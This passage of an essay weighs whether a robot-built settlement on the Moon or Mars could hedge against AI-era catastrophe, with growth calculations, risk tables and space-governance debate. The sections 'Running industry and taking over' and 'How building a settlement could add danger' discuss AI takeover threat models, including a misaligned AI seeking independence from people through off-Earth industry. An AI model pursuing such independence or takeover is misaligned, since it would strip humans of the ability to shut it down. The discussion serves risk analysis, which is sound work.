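| 5 years | 66 years | 42 years | 29 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the initial amount of machinery. Landing ten Starships of equipment instead of one saves only 3.3 doublings, a quarter of the total, while cutting the doubling time from two years to one halves the time needed.

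If 5 percent of the mass still had to come from Earth, the cargo would be about 50,000 tonnes, or 500 landings, a twentieth of what Musk's plan requires. The 1980 factory would have needed 20 percent of each copy from Earth. At that share, the cargo would be about 200,000 tonnes.

Most of this cargo would have to arrive near the end of construction. With a one-year doubling time, the robots would build 78 percent of the final mass in the last 26 months, the interval between launch windows to Mars. That would take about 39,000 tonnes of imported parts, so nearly 400 ships would have to leave in a single window. A settlement on the Moon could spread out its deliveries, because ships can leave for the Moon far more often.

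Even with a million tonnes of machinery, the settlement would remain an outpost until its robots could make the last 5 percent themselves. It would also need homes, and at the space station's 60 tonnes per person, housing a million people would take 60 million tonnes of structures. A million tonnes of machines could build those in about seven more doubling times, copying themselves for the first six and building homes during the seventh. Building homes for 17,000 people would take only one doubling time.

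### Lunar factories and robots in 2026

SpaceX has the most ambitious plans for industry on the Moon. In the document it published before selling shares to the public, it proposed factories that would make AI satellites from lunar materials and chips shipped from Earth (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). The factories would make the satellites' solar panels and heat radiators. A mass driver, a long electromagnetic track, would then launch the finished satellites from the Moon without rockets. This would roughly match the third generation in Metzger's scheme, which makes most things locally but imports its chips.

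NASA may pay for some of the transport. On 7 November 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries to the Moon over the next decade. It is also paying companies to develop ways to generate power there and transmit it wirelessly.

In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, the construction scientist Patrick Suermann told Kovac that lunar manufacturing isn't ludicrous and would probably make economic sense, because launching a satellite from the Moon takes less fuel. Fuel is usually a small part of the cost of a launch, so the larger saving would come from needing a much smaller rocket, or none. But someone would first have to pay for the factory, and SpaceX's space business lost $542 million in the quarter it reported in August.

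The satellites are for orbital computing, or running AI in space on solar power. SpaceX has applied to operate a million of them, and The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* lists Starcloud, Google and Blue Origin as competitors. Musk called the idea a "no-brainer" in January 2026, but by April SpaceX was warning investors that it relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. The same warning covered settlements on the Moon and Mars, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that the plans will fail.

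The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a catalogue of objects in orbit, told Scientific American that dead satellites would be the biggest problem. If one percent of a million satellites failed, 10,000 would be drifting out of control.

If orbital computing makes money, it could pay for mines, solar-cell factories and robots on the Moon. But SpaceX would have much less reason to make this industry independent of Earth. Chips are light and valuable, so importing them would probably stay cheaper than building a lunar chip factory. The last few percent of parts are the hardest to make and the least profitable, but a settlement could not survive without Earth unless it could make them.

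Musk says robots will help build factories on the Moon but has given no details. In *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, Wall (2026) presumes Musk means Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. As of May 2025, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, at a cost of roughly $30,000 to $150,000 each. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they noted rapid improvement. No humanoid robot has worked on the Moon or Mars, where the dust is abrasive and nobody can come to repair a jammed joint.

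Specialised robots have done better in orderly surroundings. Metzger describes a Japanese factory where robots made about fifty new robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to thirty days. But that factory was in an industrial country that could supply whatever it didn't make, and robots on the Moon would still need a way to make or obtain those things.

Extracting materials is at an even earlier stage. In 2008 and 2010, engineers on a Hawaiian volcano tested equipment for making oxygen from soil. The Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen on Mars in two years, an amount the gas plant in Metzger's first set of machines would make in about four minutes. Nobody has refined metal or made a solar cell on another world, so even the first of his generations of machines has not begun.

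### What intelligence cannot speed up

Even with better AI, the orbits of Earth and Mars would allow a launch window only about every 26 months, so there would be only six during thirteen years of industrial growth on Mars. If a vital machine failed in an unforeseen way, a replacement could take up to 32 months to arrive, with 26 months of waiting and six of travel. AI could reduce the need for replacements by teaching robots to improvise, and faster ships could shorten the voyage. But while the industry still depended on imports, one missing part could stop its growth for longer than its doubling time.

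The Moon avoids most of these delays but has little carbon or nitrogen in its soil. Metzger and colleagues propose getting both from ice near the poles, which they think contains large quantities. Much of the evidence comes from a single crater, where NASA crashed a rocket stage in 2009 and analyzed the material it threw up. The team also says that the polar ice is limited and that industry should move to the asteroid belt as soon as possible. AI could help find these elements and recycle them almost perfectly, but a growing population would still need more of them every year.

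AI might predict from animal studies how low gravity affects pregnancy, but doctors would still have to wait for the first children to grow up to see how low gravity had affected them. Robots could keep building during that time.

Regulation could also slow the work. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A company needs licences for its launches and radio frequencies, and approval to launch a nuclear reactor. AI could write the applications in minutes, but officials would still have to decide whether to trust them. The argument by Kapoor and colleagues that institutions determine how fast change happens applies here, though less strongly than on Earth, because a factory on the Moon has no neighbours to object to it and robots don't need the safety rules that protect a crew.

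Suppose building a settlement would take people a hundred years, and ten of those years would be spent on waits that AI can't shorten. If AI did everything else ten times faster, the project would take 10 + 90/10, or 19 years. If AI did it a hundred times faster, the project would still take almost 11 years. Beyond a certain point, smarter AI would make little difference, and settlers would gain more from shortening the waits in other ways.

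### The case against explosive growth

Many economists doubt that AI would make the economy grow explosively. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. For example, machines made farming far more productive, and as a result it shrank as a share of the economy while people spent their time on other things. If robots did 95 percent of the work of building a factory and people had to do the rest, the same number of people could build at most twenty times as many factories.

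MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that earlier machines always needed people to work alongside them, so a shortage of people eventually limited growth. If robots could do almost all skilled work, including making more robots, that limit would disappear. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long it would take to automate the last few tasks. These might include repairing unfamiliar faults or working with damaged parts, which robots on the Moon would have to do constantly.

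Critics can also question the historical examples. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But these industries were small when they grew fastest, and they could draw workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy. The whole economy can't grow this way because it has nothing larger to draw on. The first factories on the Moon could, since Earth would supply their designs and the parts that are hardest to make. Their early growth might therefore be fast, then slow as their needs outgrew shipments from Earth.

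Another objection is that automated industry might have little reason to leave Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the world could use a hundred times as much energy as now by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans. Industry could double in size six or seven times before it needed more energy than that. Factory owners might want satellites or compete for resources in space, but they could meet most demand more cheaply on Earth, so somebody would have to build a self-sufficient settlement on purpose.

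Launching the equipment for a settlement would be much easier to afford after an industrial explosion on Earth. If the world economy were a hundred times its present size, the $1.1 trillion cost of launching a million tonnes to Mars would be about a ten-thousandth of one year's output. Factories on Earth could then make most of the equipment and ship it, even if machines on the Moon or Mars could never copy themselves quickly.

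Critics are probably right that a one-year doubling time is too fast for the first industry off Earth, because it would have to build its own mines and power stations and wait for missing parts. Two to five years is more plausible at first. Growing from 100 tonnes to a million tonnes would then take 27 to 66 years if the doubling time stayed constant, or 11 to 42 years if the machines improved as they multiplied.

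## Whether an AI-built settlement would come in time to be a hedge

Robots directed by AI might finish a self-sufficient settlement about fifteen years after transformative AI arrives, more than ninety years earlier than the central estimate for people working without such AI. But a settlement is a hedge only if it exists before the catastrophe it is meant to survive, and AI that can build one quickly may already be able to cause that catastrophe.

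### Running industry and taking over

AI needs different abilities to build a settlement than to take over the world. Building a settlement means running mines, refineries, factories and power plants with very few human workers. To take over, AI has to overpower or control the people who could stop it, which it might manage without any robots. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares such AI to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation. They would be dangerous even though they could act only through the internet.

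In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that forecasters predict when AI could do without people. If everyone died, such AI would repair its power plants, mine quartz, make chips and go on multiplying. She thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. A misaligned AI would have to reach this stage before killing everyone, or it would soon break down too. But Cotra thinks it could plausibly take over earlier and keep people to do the physical work.

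In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she asked what would happen to an industry if all its human workers left. At "adequacy", machines alone could produce something, however slowly. At "parity", losing the people would do less damage than losing the AI. At "supremacy", output would rise without people, as it already would in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse.

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. AI would then learn mining, electrical engineering and chip-making, and companies would have to build enough robots for it to control. By the time AI reached supremacy in the industries that produce it, people would only hinder the work of sending things into space, and Cotra thinks AI could trivially take over if it tried. On her timeline, AI would surpass people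 at AI research around 2031 and could probably do without them by 2036. It might become able to take over at any point between those dates.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a much longer wait. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that AI could do without people within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He and Cotra disagree mainly about robots. Six years earlier, Lee had watched delivery robots work well on a university campus and written that they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. He thinks that even after someone builds a robot as capable as a human body, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable copies. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory also exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra replies that humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies,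 and that chips are so scarce that companies will pay to train AI to do the work of chip factory staff.

If Lee is right, the order of events is worse for settlers. He thinks AI could, in theory, run a whole society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He guesses this would take tens of millions of people, far more than anyone could send to Mars. An AI could therefore control Earth's industry through human workers long before it could build a new industry somewhere else.

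Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects the stages to follow each other quickly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave rough dates of 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. But he said he would expect the second milestone within about a year of seeing the first. His two dates are further apart than that because the gap between two medians can be longer than the typical wait between the events.

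AI will therefore probably be able to take over about a year to well over a decade before it can build a settlement. The settlement would then take many more years to finish. Whether it could still help depends on how long the danger lasts.

### How much danger would be left

Suppose the remaining risk from the AI transition halves every *m* years after transformative AI arrives. After *t* years, the share of the risk still ahead is

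2^(−*t*/*m*).

If a settlement takes 15 years to build and the risk halves every 3 years, only about 3 percent of the risk is left when the settlement is ready. If the risk halves every 20 years, about 59 percent is left.

Suppose also that the transition carries a 10 percent total risk of existential catastrophe, and that the settlement could survive a tenth of the possible failures. The earlier guesses for each type of failure imply about twice that share. A settlement that already existed when transformative AI arrived would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. The table shows how much a later one would reduce it.

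| Years for the risk to halve | Risk still ahead after 15 years | Removed if building takes 15 years | Removed if building takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.03 points | 0.001 points |
| 5 | 13% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 10 | 35% | 0.35 points | 0.13 points |
| 20 | 59% | 0.6 points | 0.35 points |

The settlement's value depends most on how long the danger lasts. Raising the halving time from 3 years to 20 makes the settlement 19 times as valuable, while doubling the total risk or the share of failures it could survive only doubles its value. A higher total risk would also usually come with a lower share of survivable failures, since the highest risk estimates mostly reflect fear of misaligned AI.

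Building faster helps only modestly. If the risk halves every 20 years, cutting construction from 15 years to 5 raises the benefit from 0.6 to 0.84 points. If the risk halves every 3 years, the same cut raises the benefit tenfold, but only to about 0.3 points.

If faster AI progress halved both the construction time and the duration of the danger, the share of the risk still ahead when the settlement was finished would stay the same. In practice, that share would probably fall, because AI can't make launch windows to Mars more frequent. A very fast transition would therefore make settlement a worse hedge, even though it would give settlers the best builders.

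The calculation also assumes that robots start work as soon as transformative AI arrives. If capable robots came ten years later, the settlement would be ready after 25 years. With a 20-year halving time, it would then remove about 0.4 points instead of 0.6.

Some dangers will probably last longer than others. Scaling the earlier guesses down to a total risk of 10 percent gives 8 percentage points for takeover, dictatorship and gradual loss of control, and 2 for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If the risk of pandemics and war halves every 20 years and the other risks halve every 3, a settlement finished after 15 years would remove about 0.85 points of risk, with less than 0.02 of that coming from the other risks. This total is higher than any in the table because, under the earlier guesses, the settlement has a 70 percent chance of surviving a plague or a nuclear war.

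### When it could still help

An AI-built settlement would be most useful if the AI were good at running machines but bad at planning a takeover. Robots may not need general intelligence to improve a great deal. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 5* points out that computer simulations still reproduce physics too poorly to train robots for many tasks that involve handling objects. AI that was excellent at programming and physics but weak elsewhere could help improve these simulations long before anyone built AI with all human abilities.

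Settlers could also do the work that such robots couldn't. Lee expects robots to do 99 percent of many jobs, with a person needed on site for the rest. On Earth, that takes a huge number of people because the jobs are scattered across the world's mines and crawl spaces. In a settlement, the machines would be close together, so a few thousand people might be enough to look after them. The settlement could then become self-sufficient years before AI could do without people. People could supervise the early work on the Moon from Earth, and each plant could have its own limited control system, so no single AI would have to understand or control the whole project.

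A slow transition would give this project time. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill argues that governments have more ways to slow physical growth than to slow software, because they can see factories and power stations going up. The United States and China might each pledge, for example, to limit how much generating capacity they build each year. If the limits covered only Earth, work in space could continue while the most dangerous changes there slowed down. But a limit on chips or power stations would do little to stop a takeover by software that already existed.

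The settlement would also have to protect against dangers that come later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives examples of possible causes. Insect-sized armed drones, one for each person alive, would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Nuclear arsenals could grow along with industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's weapons, but much more likely with orders of magnitude more of them. A settlement would add little protection against a nuclear war fought with today's arsenals, but much more if each side had a hundred times as many warheads.

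New technology could also make such a war more likely. If a country were about to complete an effective missile shield, its rivals might strike first, because the shield would let it attack without fear of retaliation. This kind of danger could return whenever one country pulled ahead, so it might last for decades after people had learned to make AI safe.

Some of these dangers might fade quickly, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest protecting people from engineered pandemics with ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens. Governments could put these in place in much less than fifteen years, and AI-run factories would make them cheap. If they did, the risk from pandemics might halve every five years instead of every twenty, and most of it would be gone before the settlement was ready. War between states with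 advanced AI is harder to prevent with equipment, so it is the better reason to keep building the settlement.

### How building a settlement could add danger

The AI that built the settlement would probably also run it, so the settlement would be exposed to any hidden faults in that AI. Settlers could replace the AI with simpler programs, but they would have to understand an industry they hadn't designed.

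A robot-built settlement could also remove one of the few limits on a misaligned AI, its dependence on people. Cotra suggests watching for steps that would reduce this dependence, since an AI planning a takeover would have to take them eventually. An off-Earth industry that made its own chips, power and robots would be a very large step, in a place where few people could intervene. A misaligned AI might therefore work hard to build it, and build it well. If people kept control of at least one essential input, such as chips from Earth, they could still shut the industry down, but the settlement would not be self-sufficient.

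Countries and companies might also race to claim the solar system's resources, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to the land that states with better weapons seized in earlier centuries. Russia, for example, increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from that land. A race in space would reward whoever was most willing to take shortcuts on safety, and more careful competitors might lower their standards to keep up.

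JordanStone argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that the first to build large numbers of solar collectors around the Sun could dominate everyone else. The collectors would power the mining of asteroids for more collectors, so their number would grow faster and faster. In one example, starting the process costs $500 million, but a rival who notices four years later has to spend $40 billion to catch up, because the collecting area has already grown eightyfold. JordanStone thinks there is about a 30 percent chance that competition within the solar system will determine humanity's long-term future, and about a 70 percent chance that competition on Earth will settle it first.

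Readers raised two good objections. One replied that industry has so much room to grow on Earth that a leading country could probably gain a decisive advantage without going into space. Another said that today's technology is as far from self-copying asteroid factories as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant, and doubted that anyone could close that gap in secret. JordanStone admits that the estimate of 20 to 60 years to build a full set of collectors is subjective. These objections make a sudden seizure of the solar system less likely, but governments might fear one anyway, and that fear alone could make them hostile to a rival's settlement.

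They already have reasons to worry about each other in space. *Today's space race could turn fatal* (Steer, 2026) describes even this year's Artemis II flight around the Moon as primarily geopolitical. A November 2026 podcast from Forethought discusses how Starship could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this lead to lock rivals out of space or undermine nuclear deterrence. Avi Parrack, a guest on the podcast, expects the United States to build the means to do so but refrain from using them. Rivals might respond by jamming satellites or attacking launch sites, which settlers would also depend on.

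Locking others out of space might be difficult. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds that an attacker could not easily do so by filling orbits with debris, because rockets could carry better shielding, which would add a large but manageable amount of weight. It leaves open whether a powerful country could stop its rivals' launches in some other way.

### Rules for expansion into space

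MacAskill wants to delay large-scale mining and settlement in space until people have time to decide how to share what is there. Governments could ban some uses of space resources, limit the quantities, or require international approval before anyone claims them. They could also agree now on rules that would take effect only if AI progress suddenly accelerated, or once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. New treaties could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. MacAskill thinks this requirement might meet little resistance because few people care about the subject yet.

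He would make such rules temporary, since nobody yet knows the right ones. A law might lapse after 20 years unless governments renewed it. His example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were not final.

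80,000 Hours' *Space governance* doubts that a serious delay is feasible. Private companies want a share of a growing industry, governments worry about spying and about rivals dominating space, and too few of them might ever agree to make a delay work. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, sees more promise in deciding in advance how to allocate property, settle disputes and restrict weapons. Its doubts about feasibility are a reasonable objection to a general ban, but a weaker one to MacAskill's conditional rules, which would cost companies nothing until the space industry had grown much larger.

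Another obstacle, according to MacAskill, is that the people who would have to negotiate these rules don't discuss them seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. American policy is also very permissive towards private mining in space. JordanStone notes that every step needed to surround the Sun with collectors is currently legal, and wants cautious rules for asteroid mining and space manufacturing before a few companies dominate them. But such rules would matter mainly if nobody had already taken control of Earth, because an AI or a dictator that had done so could ignore them.

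A delay would make a settlement slightly less useful as a hedge. If the risk halves every 20 years, a ten-year ban on building would reduce the settlement's benefit from about 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points. The ban would be worth it if it lowered the risk of a war over space, or of one country dominating all the others, by more than 0.2 points. If the risk halves every 3 years, the ban would reduce the benefit by less than 0.03 points.

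Governments might be able to agree to allow a settlement while still forbidding anyone to claim whole asteroids or surround the Sun with solar collectors, because a settlement needs very little of what is in space. But inspectors would have to check what the settlement's factories were making, because the machines that build a city could also build the collectors. JordanStone estimates a roughly 20 percent chance that somebody could disguise the start of a collector project as ordinary asteroid mining, though probably not for long.
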